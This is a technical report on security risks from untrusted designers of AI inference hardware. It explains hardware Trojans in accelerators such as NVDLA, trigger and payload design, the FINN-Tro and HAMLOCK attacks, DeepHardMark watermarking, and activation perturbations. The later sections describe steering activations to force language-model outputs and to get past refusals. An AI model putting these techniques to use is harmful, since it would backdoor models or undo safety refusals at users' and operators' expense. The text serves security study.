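# Security risks from untrusted designers of AI inference hardware

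## Why AI inference runs on hardware designed by outsiders

Inference means running a trained AI model on new inputs to get outputs. Phones do it to transcribe speech, cars to classify road signs, and data centres to answer chatbot users. Nearly all of the work is one kind of arithmetic repeated millions or billions of times. An accelerator is a chip, or a block inside a chip, that does this arithmetic quickly and with little energy.

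The company that trained an AI model and the company that sells the device it runs on often design only part of the device's inference chip, or none of it. They license ready-made circuit blocks from other firms or hire a design house. These outside firms, called third-party designers, decide what circuitry lies between the model's input and its answer. A dishonest firm, or one dishonest engineer at a firm, can add logic that the buyer never ordered.

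### What a layer computes

A neural network is a chain of layers. To produce one output value, a layer multiplies each of its inputs by a weight (a number learned in training), adds up the products and a constant, the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function *f*:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

A common choice for *f* is ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With inputs 2, 1 and 3, weights 0.5, −1 and 0.25, and a bias of 0.1, the running total goes from 1 to 0 to 0.75, and the bias brings it to 0.85, which ReLU leaves unchanged. With the same inputs, weights −0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and no bias, the total is −0.5 and the output is 0. Without such a function, a stack of layers would reduce to a single round of multiplying and adding.

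Each layer's outputs, called activations, become the inputs of the next layer. The last layer's scores are called logits, and a classifier's answer is the one with the largest logit. The intermediate computations are everything between the input and the output, including running totals.

A multiply-accumulate circuit, or MAC unit, multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs needs a million of these operations. The outputs do not depend on one another, so a chip with many MAC units can compute many of them at once, which is a large part of why accelerators outperform ordinary processors at this work.

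### One inference, stage by stage

NVIDIA has published the design of one accelerator, NVDLA, so anyone can trace how data moves through it. The consultancy BDTI reported that the core came from Xavier, NVIDIA's chip for driver assistance and autonomous vehicles. NVIDIA's *Hardware Architectural Specification* describes NVDLA as a set of separate blocks that a buyer can size for uses where cost, area or power previously ruled out inference.

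The weights and input start in the device's main memory, which is usually a separate chip because models and their intermediate values are too large for the accelerator's own memory (Lee, Ashok and colleagues, 2025, *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*). The processor sends the accelerator its settings for the first layer. A load engine then copies weights and input data into an on-chip buffer, a sequencer feeds them to the array of MAC units in the right order, and an accumulator collects the partial sums. NVIDIA's *Unit Description* lists these five parts as the pipeline for convolution, the type of layer in which one small set of weights slides across an image.

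Finished sums go to an activation unit, which looks up the value of the activation function in a table, according to RidgeRun's *NVIDIA Jetson Xavier*. A write engine then sends the results back to memory, and the load engine later fetches them as input for the next layer. When the accelerator finishes a task, it signals the processor, which issues the next one. According to NVIDIA's *NVDLA Primer*, this loop repeats until the whole network has run. The logits are then in memory, where the device's software can read them.

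According to NVIDIA's *Integrator's Manual*, the small version has 64 MAC units for 8-bit numbers and the large one has 2,048. NVIDIA puts the small version's buffer at 128 KB. At one byte per weight, a layer with a million weights would fill that buffer almost eight times over, and the 64 MAC units would need at least 15,625 rounds to process it. The chip therefore works through a model in pieces. *Evil from Within* (Warnecke, Speith and colleagues, 2023) notes that accelerators in general cannot hold an entire model, so software streams the weights to them during the computation. Over a full inference, though, all the weights in use pass through the chip, as do the input, the sums and the activations.

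Commercial cores have much the same parts; the manual for one Arm core lists a weight decoder, a MAC unit and an activation output unit. Accelerators for language models keep this basic design and add to it. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (Das, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes compute units, on-chip memory, load engines, an interconnect that carries data between the blocks, and a control unit that schedules everything. Such a chip first processes the whole prompt in large matrix multiplications, then generates the answer piece by piece. While generating, it repeatedly reads the KV cache, a store of intermediate values from the text so far, and memory speed often limits how fast the chip runs.

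### Energy, memory and delay

A company could avoid much of this by sending every input to a data centre. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) gives faster responses, less network traffic and privacy as reasons to run inference on the device instead. In health care and finance, privacy is often also a legal matter. For some uses, delay alone rules out a data centre. A car at 108 km/h travels three metres in a tenth of a second, so its pedestrian detection cannot wait for a weak mobile signal. The drawback of on-device inference, according to the same review, is that phones, wearables and sensors have little computing capacity, memory, storage and battery.

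Specialised circuits can reduce the energy that inference uses. Arm claims that its small neural processors use up to 90% less energy for tasks such as speech recognition than earlier generations of its Cortex-M microcontroller designs. This is a vendor's best case, so the claim of a reduction is more trustworthy than the exact figure. Arm offers the larger Ethos-U85 with 128 to 2,048 MAC units. The journalist Gareth Halfacree reported that Arm was aiming for a power draw in milliwatts for this processor but had not yet shared detailed measurements. Some of the saving comes from moving data less. Arm explains that the Ethos-U85 can chain two operations together, which avoids writing an intermediate result to memory and reading it back.

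Quantisation, the storing of weights and activations with fewer bits, is the other answer. Software usually computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which, as Warnecke and colleagues note, are inefficient in hardware. In a simple scheme, engineers pick a step size *s* and replace each weight *w* by the nearest whole number of steps:

$$q = \mathrm{round}(w/s), \qquad w \approx s\,q$$

With a step of 0.01, a weight of 0.417 becomes the integer 42, which represents 0.42. If the integers fit into 8 bits, a million weights take up one megabyte instead of four, and the multipliers shrink too. The rounding errors usually do little harm because neural networks tolerate small random disturbances. Lee and colleagues point out that hardware designers often rely on this tolerance.

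How far a company can push this depends on the kind of chip. An ASIC is built for one purpose, and nobody can change its circuit after manufacture. An FPGA leaves the factory as a grid of general-purpose logic, which its owner configures by loading a file called the bitstream. Das and colleagues rate ASICs higher on throughput and energy efficiency and FPGAs higher on flexibility. An ASIC is usually the better choice for a battery-powered product that sells in the millions, but designing one is slow and expensive.

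### Why companies buy designs from others

Few device makers have the staff to design an inference chip alone, and fewer have a reason to. Most of a chip consists of parts that customers don't notice, such as memory controllers and the interconnect. Firms sell these parts as IP cores, ready-made circuit designs that a buyer builds into a larger chip. In an announcement by Arteris (2026), which licenses interconnects, a manager at the design-service provider IC-Link says that each new generation of manufacturing technology requires slow, costly rework of the circuits that move data on and off the chip. The manager adds that reusing designs frees a team to concentrate on the accelerator.

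Both companies make money from that argument, but customers do act as if it were true. SiEngine, a Chinese maker of chips for cars, licensed the on-chip interconnect again after using it in several earlier generations, according to Arteris (2026). This also matters for security because an interconnect carries data between the blocks it joins, even though it does no neural arithmetic. A buyer who designs the MAC array in-house may therefore still depend on an outsider for the wires that feed it.

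### The design chain

Many parties work on a chip between the first idea and the finished device. The steps below are in a typical order, although companies combine and split them in different ways.

| Step | What happens | Who usually does it | What a dishonest party could alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The buyer sets speed, power, number formats and interfaces | Device maker, often with a design house | Features with a plausible excuse, such as a spare debugging port |
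| Circuit description | Engineers write the logic in a hardware description language | In-house team or design house | Any logic in the blocks they write |
| IP cores | The integrator wires in licensed blocks | IP vendor | Any logic inside the core, in every chip that uses it |
| Synthesis | A compiler turns the description into a netlist, a list of logic gates and their connections | Integrator or design house, with a software vendor's tools | Gates and connections, including some with no counterpart in the description |
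| Layout | Engineers place the gates and route the wires | Design house or contractor | Extra gates, changed wiring |
| Fabrication | A foundry, a factory that makes chips from other firms' designs, produces the silicon | Foundry | Small additions in free space, changed transistors |
| Testing | Testers run input patterns through finished chips | Foundry or test contractor | No circuitry, but they can skip tests or pass bad chips |
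| Model compilation | A second compiler converts the trained network for the chip | Device maker, often with the accelerator vendor's tools | Weights, their place in memory, the order of operations |

Warnecke and colleagues list four ways to tamper with a chip: a designer manipulates the design files, an IP vendor supplies a compromised core, an outsider intercepts files as they pass between companies, or the manufacturer changes the circuit before production. They add that one dishonest party is often enough. Tampering is easier for whoever writes the circuit description, because they work with named signals and know which one carries the output. An engineer further down the chain sees a vast number of unnamed gates and must first work out which wire matters.

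Model compilation often happens long after the chip is made, and people easily forget it. *Bare-Metal RISC-V + NVDLA SoC for Efficient Deep Learning Inference* (2025) describes a typical arrangement in which developers convert each trained network once into processor code and a weight file, with the help of a software simulation of NVDLA. For FPGAs, the equivalent weak point is the software that generates the bitstream. Amgain, Lobo and colleagues warn in *HAMLOCK* (2025) that a malicious toolchain could corrupt the assignment of weights to on-chip memory.

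NVIDIA supplies integrators of NVDLA with testbenches and synthesis scripts along with the design. This is convenient and normal practice, but it leaves a gap in testing if an integrator runs only the supplied tests, because the designer wrote them.

### The hardware Trojan

A hardware Trojan is hidden malicious logic in a circuit. It generally has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and a payload, the action it then takes. The trigger mainly serves to keep the Trojan from being detected in testing. If the trigger is one particular 64-bit value, a tester trying a billion random values per second would need about 585 years on average to hit it, while the attacker, who knows the value, needs one attempt.

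Most of the published triggers that Lee and colleagues survey are activated by a rare data value or a particular input image, since researchers usually assume that the attacker has some control over the model's input. For a car, that input could be a patch on a road sign. Some triggers require a sequence of rare inputs, which makes accidental activation during testing even less likely. Others depend on the accelerator's control signals instead of the data. For example, repeated access to one memory address can activate a Trojan, because normal operation steps through addresses in a regular order. A few Trojans have no trigger and run all the time, and they escape notice only because their effect is limited to certain images.

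A Trojan's payload can compromise confidentiality, integrity or availability. It can leak secrets such as weights or user data, falsify results by changing weights, arithmetic or outputs, or deny service, for instance by draining the battery. Some Trojans sit only partly in the chip. Amgain and colleagues, for example, split theirs between altered weights and added circuitry.

### Designer, foundry and later intruder

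If a foundry adds a Trojan, its customer can in principle photograph the finished chip layer by layer and compare it with the layout it sent to the foundry. The comparison is slow and destroys the chip, but the customer has a golden reference, a version known to be clean. If the designer adds the Trojan, the customer has no clean version to compare against, because the Trojan is already in the files that everyone downstream treats as correct, and a foundry that follows those files will build it into the chip. Warnecke and colleagues rule out comparison for this reason. They also doubt formal verification, since the malicious party would carry it out, and see reverse engineering of the circuit as the only viable option, though a hard one.

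A hacker who attacks a device already in use has to work with the hardware as built. They can read memory chips, tap the wires to them, or study a side channel, which is information that leaks through power use, timing or radiation. Accelerators make side-channel attacks laborious because many MAC units run at once and a power measurement blends their activity. Lee and colleagues report that an attempt to read weights from a commercial edge accelerator this way did not entirely succeed even on very basic networks. Remote tampering with memory is possible but erratic. Lee and colleagues cite an attack that flipped about 20 bits in under 100 seconds, while Warnecke and colleagues cite work in which a single flip could take days. A designer can connect extra logic directly to the relevant wires, and so does not need to infer values from noise or flip bits by stressing the memory.

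Accelerators usually exist before the models that will run on them, so a hardware Trojan aimed at one model needs either a very general payload or a later update. Warnecke and colleagues use a later update. In their scenario, one party plants dormant logic in the chip, and someone with access to the deployed device, possibly a different party, extracts the model and programs the Trojan to match it. This approach makes the attack stronger but much harder to carry out, and they consider it within reach of nation-states and multinational corporations.

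The attacker's handicap is smaller when the customer and designer work closely together. Amgain and colleagues assume that the attacker has full access to the model, because in their scenario the customer hands it over for deployment on the new chip. This seems realistic for small firms that buy a complete service, but less obviously so for a company that licenses one core and keeps its weights private.

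### Who designs inference chips in 2026

Companies now routinely license neural-processor cores from outside designers. Ceva (2026) announced in July that an unnamed "major U.S. software and AI platform company" would build its own chip for personal devices around Ceva's NeuPro-M core. Ceva says it also worked with the customer on optimisations for the customer's intended AI workloads, so it knew something about what the chip would run, though it does not say whether it saw any weights. Halfacree reported that Arm licensed the Ethos-U85 to chip makers including Alif and Infineon.

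The designer and the foundry can also be the same company. Evertiq's *GF completes acquisition of Synopsys' ARC processor IP business* (2026) reports that GlobalFoundries, a large contract manufacturer, now owns two families of processor and AI cores with more than 300 licensees combined. A customer who licenses a core from GlobalFoundries and has it made there loses one chance for an independent party to notice something odd.

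The best-known recent case in data centres is Jalapeño, a chip for language-model inference. OpenAI (2026) says that it designed the chip itself, and that Broadcom contributed silicon implementation and networking and Celestica contributed expertise in boards and racks. Getting from the first design to a finished file for the factory took nine months. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC manufactures the chip, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*. "Silicon implementation" generally means the later design steps, from circuit description towards layout, so even a company that designs its own accelerator may leave an outsider in charge of the netlist.

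Broadcom does similar work for other companies. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026) reports that it helped Google develop its TPU accelerators under a partnership that now runs to 2031, and The Daily Upside's *Broadcom Emerges as Anthropic IPO's Big Winner* adds Meta to the list of partners. Anthropic plans to run very large numbers of TPUs, which Asianet Newsable's *Broadcom Sees $230B In AI Revenue By 2028* describes as "Broadcom-designed". Google did part of the design work on these chips, but Anthropic will rely entirely on the work of other firms, including Google, a direct competitor. Amazon and Microsoft have their own designs, and Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) reports that Anthropic wants its own too.

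None of these reports alleges tampering. A company such as Broadcom would also lose far more than a small IP vendor if someone found a Trojan in its designs. That risk deters the firm, but it deters a bribed employee or an intruder in the firm's network much less.

Research on Trojans in accelerators has mostly focused on cars, cameras and other edge devices. Amgain and colleagues explain that these products have tight area and power limits and therefore need custom chips, which come from long supply chains. They exclude commercial GPUs and CPUs as general-purpose hardware. A model owner who rents GPUs also relies on a circuit that someone else designed, so this exclusion does not show that GPUs are safe. However, applying results from small edge chips to a data-centre processor relies on argument rather than direct testing. Custom inference chips such as Jalapeño are far larger than any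 chip in these experiments, but they come from the same kind of design chain.

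## What a designer of part of an accelerator can read and change

Most research on attacks against AI models assumes that the chip has not been tampered with. An attacker who controls only the input can, for example, stick a patch on a road sign. One who has the model file can alter the weights before anyone loads them, and one with malicious software on the device, or a probe on its memory, can reach the same data while the device runs. A malicious accelerator designer's main advantage over that last attacker is that the circuit they add handles the data after most checks have finished, though they don't necessarily reach more data.

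| Attacker | What the attacker reads | What the attacker changes | Checks that miss the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input only | The model's answers, sometimes its scores | The input, often within tight limits | Checks of the model file and of the chip, since both are genuine |
| Model file | Architecture and weights | Weights, before deployment | Accuracy tests on ordinary inputs; inspection of the chip |
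| Host software or memory | Weights, inputs, outputs, and intermediate values that pass through main memory | The same data, while the device runs | One-off checks of the model file before loading; inspection of the chip |
| Accelerator designer | Whatever passes through the designer's circuit | The same values, and the arithmetic on them | Checks of the input, the model file and main memory |

An attacker with the model file usually plants a backdoor, a change that makes the model give a wrong answer only when a certain pattern appears in the input. Accuracy tests miss it, so defenders also scan models for signs of such backdoors. Amgain and colleagues get past these scans by leaving the backdoor in the model incomplete. Their altered model answers correctly even when the pattern appears, unless it runs on an accelerator with circuitry added to complete the backdoor. A cryptographic check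 of the model file doesn't help against a designer either because, as Warnecke and colleagues point out, the file stays genuine if the tampering happens inside the accelerator.

A host attacker can read nearly as much as a designer. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) describes the Hermes attack, in which someone with physical access to a GPU extracts entire models from unencrypted traffic on PCIe, the link between a processor and an accelerator card. Many accelerators also write each layer's output to main memory, where host software may be able to read it. Encrypting the link and the memory would block this attacker, but not a designer whose circuit receives the data after decryption, because ordinary multipliers only work on unencrypted numbers.

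A designer can change values without any channel out of the device, but needs one to make use of the values a circuit reads, because the designer may be thousands of kilometres away. The channel could be a hidden pattern in the outputs or an accomplice nearby. Host malware has an advantage here because it can often send what it finds over the network.

A buyer can check for tampering by comparing the finished device's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. Amgain and colleagues stress that testing the whole device differs from testing the model alone, since only the device gives wrong answers. The comparison reveals the tampering only if the buyer's test inputs include the trigger, which is unlikely to happen by chance.

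### Which values pass through which part

How much the designer of one part can read and change depends heavily on the part. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examines the module of NVDLA that receives the processor's settings for each layer. Each request to the module has 16 bits for an address, 32 for data and two for control, and none of these 50 bits identifies the sender. In simulation, 30 of 31 test requests reached a block inside the accelerator, and the other went to an address not assigned to any block. The paper doesn't conclude that NVDLA chips in use are vulnerable, because the surrounding chip may filter requests before they reach the module.

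Weights and activations don't pass through this module, but the settings determine where in memory the accelerator fetches and stores them. Someone who controls the settings may therefore be able to expose or redirect weights, activations and outputs without changing any arithmetic.

The load engine handles all the weights, inputs and activations that come from main memory. Warnecke and colleagues studied this part in the DPU, a commercial accelerator core from Xilinx. In their set-up, one load instruction fetches 64 lines of 16 bytes and specifies their source and destination addresses. A designer can use these addresses to tell one piece of the model from another. The data are then stored in on-chip memory before any arithmetic starts, so the team chose this point to replace selected weights.

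The on-chip memory has 34 banks of 2,048 lines each, about 1.1 megabytes in total. Sixteen banks always hold activations, 17 hold weights and one holds biases, so a designer can tell from the bank number alone what kind of value a line contains.

The designer of a single MAC unit can read and change the least, because the unit receives only one weight and one activation at a time. Thousands of these pairs pass through it during an inference, but they are usually spread across many neurons (the units of a layer, each producing one output value). The designer of the accumulator is better placed, because the accumulator collects the sums for whole neurons.

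The activation unit usually produces far fewer values than the multipliers, and each value is a neuron's whole output to the next layer. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, list multiplication, accumulation and the activation function as natural places for a Trojan, because the computation already divides into these steps.

The write engine never handles weights. But if the accelerator computes the last layer, the logits pass through the write engine, so a designer who controls only that block can still choose the model's answer. An interconnect between the accelerator and main memory carries nearly all the data except the running totals.

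Logits are easier to reach in dataflow accelerators than in accelerators that share units between layers. *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) distinguishes accelerators that reuse the same units for successive layers from dataflow accelerators, in which each layer has its own units. With shared units, logits travel the same path as all other activations, so the added logic needs some way to identify the last layer. In a dataflow accelerator, the last unit produces only logits.

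Ahmed and colleagues exploit this in FINN, a compiler that converts trained networks into dataflow circuits for FPGAs. Their attacker corrupts the compiler but has no access to the victim's model or training data. In the harshest variant, the added logic counts inferences and, from the fifth one on, raises the score of one fixed class. On an FPGA board, this cut the accuracy of a ten-class image classifier from 84% to 10%, the same as giving every image the same label. An attacker can therefore carry out crude sabotage without knowing the model, but generally needs to know it to make precise changes to a hidden layer (one between the input and the last layer).

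### Splitting the network at one layer

Clements and Lao describe the designer's position by cutting a network *F* with *L* layers in two after layer *l*. The first part turns the input *x* into the activations $H_l$, and the second part turns those activations into the answer:

$$H_l = F_{0:l}(x), \qquad F(x) = F_{l+1:L}(H_l)$$

An input attacker picks a change *r* to the input, so the network computes $F(x + r)$. A hardware attacker leaves *x* alone and picks a change *p* to the activations:

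$$\tilde{F}(x) = F_{l+1:L}(H_l + p)$$

Clements and Lao require the changed activations to stay within the layer's normal range. The activation function tanh outputs values between −1 and 1, so the Trojan's values must stay within those limits too. ReLU has no upper limit, but the chip's number format imposes one. For example, with signed 8-bit integers and a step size of 0.01, the largest possible value is 1.27.

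A very small network is enough to show the difference between the two attackers. It has two inputs, two hidden values and two scores:

$$h_1 = x_1 + x_2, \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2)$$

$$A = h_1, \qquad B = 2h_2$$

The inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the network outputs the class with the higher score. For *x* = (0.6, 0.4), the hidden values are 1.0 and 0.2. Score A is 1.0 and score B is 0.4, so the network outputs A.

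Suppose an input attacker wants B to win but may change each input by at most 0.05. As long as $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, the gap between the scores is

$$B - A = 2(x_1 - x_2) - (x_1 + x_2) = x_1 - 3x_2$$

which is −0.6 at the start. The attacker's best option is to raise $x_1$ to 0.65 and lower $x_2$ to 0.35, but the gap only rises to −0.4, and A still wins.

A hardware attacker can raise $h_2$ alone from 0.2 to 0.6. Score B becomes 1.2 while A stays at 1.0, so B wins. The ordinary input (0.8, 0.2) produces the same pair of hidden values, 1.0 and 0.6, so a monitor that checked whether the hidden values looked normal would find nothing wrong.

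An input attacker with no bound could also win, by submitting (0.8, 0.2). Being allowed to change each input by anything more than 0.15 would be enough. The hardware attacker's advantage here comes from facing a different limit. The input attacker has to keep the input close to the original, perhaps because a person would notice a larger change or because the attacker controls only a sticker in a corner of the image. The hardware attacker has to keep $h_2$ within its normal range, which leaves much more room in this case.

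A hardware Trojan can also produce combinations of $h_1$ and $h_2$ that no input can. Since $x_2$ is never negative, $h_2$ can never exceed $h_1$ in an unmodified chip. The Trojan could set $h_1$ to 0.3 and $h_2$ to 0.9, each within its own range, and B would win by 1.8 to 0.3. Checking the two values together would catch this, but checking each separately would not.

To find a good *p*, the attacker works out how strongly each hidden value affects the scores. In the example, B wins if $h_2$ increases by more than 0.3 or $h_1$ decreases by more than 0.6, so $h_2$ needs the smaller change. For larger networks, Clements and Lao calculate the effect of every value in $H_l$ on every score, change the most influential value, and repeat until the answer changes. They tested this method in simulation on small image classifiers. The calculations require the weights of all the layers after *l*.

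### What limits a partial designer

A real designer may not have those weights, since accelerators usually exist before the models that will run on them. Clements and Lao instead assume that the attacker works on a chip for one well-trained model, possibly with the weights wired into the circuit, and so knows every weight but not the training or test data. This assumption fits a product with one fixed function better than a licensed core.

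Even a designer who knows the model has to make the added logic act at the right moment. The DPU receives only part of a layer's weights and data at a time, without anything that identifies the network they belong to or what they mean. The logic must find its target from local clues such as an address, a count or a bit pattern, which can easily stop working. For example, if the device maker recompiles the model, the same weights may end up at different addresses.

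The intermediate values may not contain a clear signal either. Amgain and colleagues found no single neuron in a model with a conventional backdoor that cleanly separated inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. A circuit would have had to combine many neurons to detect the trigger, which takes a lot of logic. They therefore adjusted the weights so that up to three neurons react unusually strongly to the trigger. This attack requires a designer who can alter the model as well as the chip.

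A Trojan also has little storage. The accelerator can't hold a whole model, so the Trojan can't hold a second, malicious version of one and can store only a few replacement values. Every pattern that its logic checks for also takes up space.

Timing may be harder to get around. A chip's slowest chain of gates, the critical path, limits its clock speed. The FPGA board in *FINN-Tro* ran at 100 MHz, which leaves 10 nanoseconds per cycle. Extra gates on the critical path would force a slower clock or cause errors, and a buyer might notice either. Amgain and colleagues save logic by monitoring only the sign bit or the eight exponent bits of an activation instead of the whole number. Ahmed and colleagues first collect all the logits in a small queue. Their design ran at close to the speed of the clean one but used up to 6.7% more logic cells for the smaller of their two networks.

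Finally, each block handles only the operations that the accelerator's software maps to it. If an array of 256 multipliers splits 1,000,000 multiplications evenly, each multiplier does about 3,906 of them, or 0.4%. Altering one multiplier leaves the other 99.6% of the multiplications correct, so the error may well have little effect on the network's output. The alteration may also change more than the designer wants. If an attack needs only ten wrong products, the other 3,896 are side effects that could show up in testing. A trigger can suppress most of these, but it takes up space and time that the designer may not have.

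### DeepHardMark: the same power in honest hands

Honest designers run into the same mapping problem when they try to mark a chip as their own. A foundry might secretly make and sell extra chips, or a rival might copy a design. *DeepHardMark* (Clements and Lao, 2022) proposes a watermark that works like a hardware Trojan. The designer chooses a network (the key model) and an input (the key sample). Small changes in the circuit make the key model give a predetermined wrong answer on the key sample. An unmarked chip gives the normal answer, so the designer can test a suspect device by running the pair on it, even remotely.

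The method has to find changes that a small number of altered blocks can produce. Let the chip have *M* blocks and the key model *N* operations. A table *H* with *M* rows and *N* columns contains a 1 wherever a block performs an operation and a 0 everywhere else. (This *H* has nothing to do with the activations $H_l$ above.) A list *B* of *M* zeros and ones marks the blocks that the designer will alter. If δ is the list of desired changes, one for each operation, the changes that the hardware can actually make are

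$$\delta_k = \delta \odot (BH)$$

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. With two blocks and six operations, block 1 might perform operations 1, 3 and 5, and block 2 the others. If the designer alters only block 1, then *B* = (1, 0) and *BH* = (1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0). The changes to operations 2, 4 and 6 drop out, however useful they would have been. Clements and Lao call the result a block-constrained perturbation.

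An algorithm then searches for a δ and a *B* that together produce the agreed wrong answer, with as few ones in *B* as possible. It alternates between improving δ with *B* fixed and improving *B* with δ fixed. A second step removes changes that contribute little. Finally, the designer translates each remaining change into two small circuits. One compares a block's input with a stored bit pattern, and the other flips certain output bits when the pattern matches.

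The change to $h_2$ in the earlier example would need very little logic of this kind. With a step size of 0.01, the chip stores 0.2 as the integer 20 and 0.6 as 60. In binary, these are 00010100 and 00111100, which differ in only two places, so the second circuit would flip two bits.

Clements and Lao tested the method on an array of 32 × 32 MAC units. The key model was ResNet18, a common image classifier, trained separately on the image sets CIFAR-10 (ten classes), CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). Accuracy changes are in percentage points.

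| Images | Operations changed | Success on key samples | Accuracy change, key model | Accuracy change, other models | Extra chip area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18% | 100% | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.22% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.29% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.72% |
| ImageNet | 0.15% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.99% |

The perfect success rate is partly due to the set-up, since the algorithm is allowed to alter more blocks until it finds a solution. When Clements and Lao accepted a success rate of 80%, both the accuracy change and the share of altered blocks halved. The paper's abstract gives the accuracy loss on ImageNet as 0.009%, far below the 0.67 points in the detailed results, and the larger figure is safer to use. Because blocks are shared, the added circuits also fired by accident when other CIFAR-10 models ran on the marked hardware, in 0.14% to 0.78% of evaluations, depending on the model.

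These results come from a software simulation, which measured the effect on the models' answers, and from design tools, which estimated how much hardware the circuits need. For one randomly chosen set of changes on an FPGA, the estimate was eight extra logic cells on top of 4,427. Neither test ran the key model on a marked physical chip.

*Reliable Hardware Watermarks for Deep Learning Systems* (Clements and Lao, 2024) extended the method to larger models and an array of 128 × 128 units. It replaced the slow search in the second step with a gradient-based one, which uses the slope of the error to decide which changes to keep. The success rate stayed above 90% on large image classifiers and was similar on image models built as transformers, the architecture behind modern language models. On two models that rate the sentiment of film reviews, it fell but stayed above 65%, with changes to less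 than 0.001% of the operations.

A watermarker chooses the key model and has plenty of time to study it, whereas a dishonest designer has to work with the victim's model. DeepHardMark is therefore good evidence that changes to a few shared blocks can control an answer when the designer knows the model, the input and the mapping. It provides little evidence about designers who lack that knowledge.

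### Changing activations in language models

Language models produce long texts instead of one label, so an attacker might want to control many outputs at once. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) measured how much of a model's output an attacker can control by changing its activations. The experiments changed activations in software, not on a chip, right after the model's first step, which turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of *d* numbers. Fort was mainly concerned about systems that feed images or retrieved documents into a model as activations.

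For each attack, an optimisation procedure searched for changes that would make the model continue a given text with a random sequence chosen in advance. Fort found that the longest sequence the attacker could force, with a 50% success rate, followed a simple rule:

$$t_{\max} = \kappa f \frac{a}{n}$$

Here *a* is the number of input tokens whose activations the attacker controls, *f* is the fraction of the *d* numbers they may change, and *n* is the number of different texts for which the same change has to work. The constant κ depends on the model. For Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion weights, it was about 128, so an attacker with full control over one token's activations could dictate about 128 tokens of output. If the attacker could change only a quarter of the numbers, and the same change had to work for two texts, the rule gives about 16 tokens.

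Fort expected κ to grow in proportion to *d*, and reported that the ratio between them was remarkably constant. The data support this only roughly. The attacker needed between 15 and 24 numbers per forced token in the Pythia family, but 48 in Phi-1, a Microsoft model with the same *d* as Pythia-1.4B. All the models were small, with at most 2.8 billion weights, so the rule is an early result that may not hold for current systems.

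In the smallest Pythia model, an attacker who could only swap input tokens needed to control about eight of them to force one output token. An attacker who could change activations needed to control only about 1/24 of one token's activations, which makes the activation attack roughly 200 times stronger. Part of this gap may come from the token search, which picked one token at a time and could have missed better combinations. Per bit the attacker controlled, the two attacks were about equally strong. The activation attack does better mainly because one token's activations contain far more bits than the choice of a token.

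A chip designer could not copy this attack directly. Fort's procedure ran up to 300 optimisation steps for each attack, with full access to the model, and a small Trojan has no room for such calculations. The designer would have to compute the change in advance for a text they expect. If they don't know the exact text, one change has to work for many texts and can force fewer tokens in each. For *n* = 128 texts, the rule predicts about one forced token per text, though Fort tested only up to eight texts. Fort also set no explicit limit on the size of the changes, so some may have fallen outside the model's normal range.

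Later work has the looser goal of making models comply with requests they are trained to refuse. In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025), the attacker changes activations at one layer while the model writes its answer. The attacker scales the changes to the same average and spread as the original activations, a constraint similar to the range limit that Clements and Lao set. The researchers collected 4,862 successful attacks across eight models, but this count alone doesn't give a success rate. They also present a fine-tuning method that makes models more resistant.

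*Amnesia* (2026) reports that adding a suitable vector (a list of numbers) to the activations of a single layer can get past a model's refusals. The method requires no change to the weights and no large dataset, but the researchers had to find the vector and its strength by trial and error. They don't claim that the method works on architectures they didn't test.

Neither study involves altered hardware, but adding a stored vector would suit a circuit better than Fort's tailored changes. For a model with 2,048 activations per token at 16 bits each, the vector takes up 4 kilobytes. The circuit would still have to identify the right layer's activations in the data passing through. The vector also depends on the model, which may not exist yet when the designer finishes the chip.

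## What the intermediate computations reveal about inputs and models

Reading intermediate values is easier than changing them, because the designer can collect activations first, identify the model later, and do the heavy calculations on an ordinary computer. Precise changes require the weights of the layers after the point of attack, while reconstructing the input usually requires the weights of the layers before it.

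### From activations back to the input

In the earlier two-input example, the hidden values were $h_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $h_2 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. Anyone who reads 1.0 and 0.2 can solve for the input:

$$x_1 = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{2} = 0.6, \qquad x_2 = \frac{h_1 - h_2}{2} = 0.4$$

ReLU destroys some information. If $h_2$ is 0, the attacker learns only the sum of the inputs and that $x_1$ is no larger than $x_2$, so they can't distinguish (0.4, 0.6) from (0.1, 0.9). But if the attacker knows that the device only receives (0.4, 0.6), (0.2, 0.6) or (0.1, 0.3), $h_1$ alone identifies the input, because the sums are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4.

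Real photographs and sentences are also a tiny subset of all possible inputs. According to *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026), language models have no inverse over all possible inputs, because their components can map different inputs to the same output, but they are invertible over the restricted set of inputs they actually receive.

For a larger network, an attacker can search for the input by optimisation. They guess an input $x'$, run it through the first *l* layers, and adjust the guess to reduce its distance from the activations they observed:

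$$D(x') = \lVert F_{0:l}(x') - H_l \rVert^2$$

Alternatively, an attacker can train a decoder, a second neural network that reconstructs the input from the activations. Training requires many pairs of inputs and activations, which the attacker can collect by running the model without seeing its weights. Once trained, a decoder works quickly, but its reconstructions are approximate and may be poor for inputs unlike its training data.

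Leakage of inputs through intermediate results is already a practical concern when several parties each run some of a language model's layers and pass the results on. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (2025) reconstructs prompts from those results. It considers three attackers with different levels of access. The weakest can make only a limited number of queries and has no auxiliary data.

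### Recovering a prompt token by token

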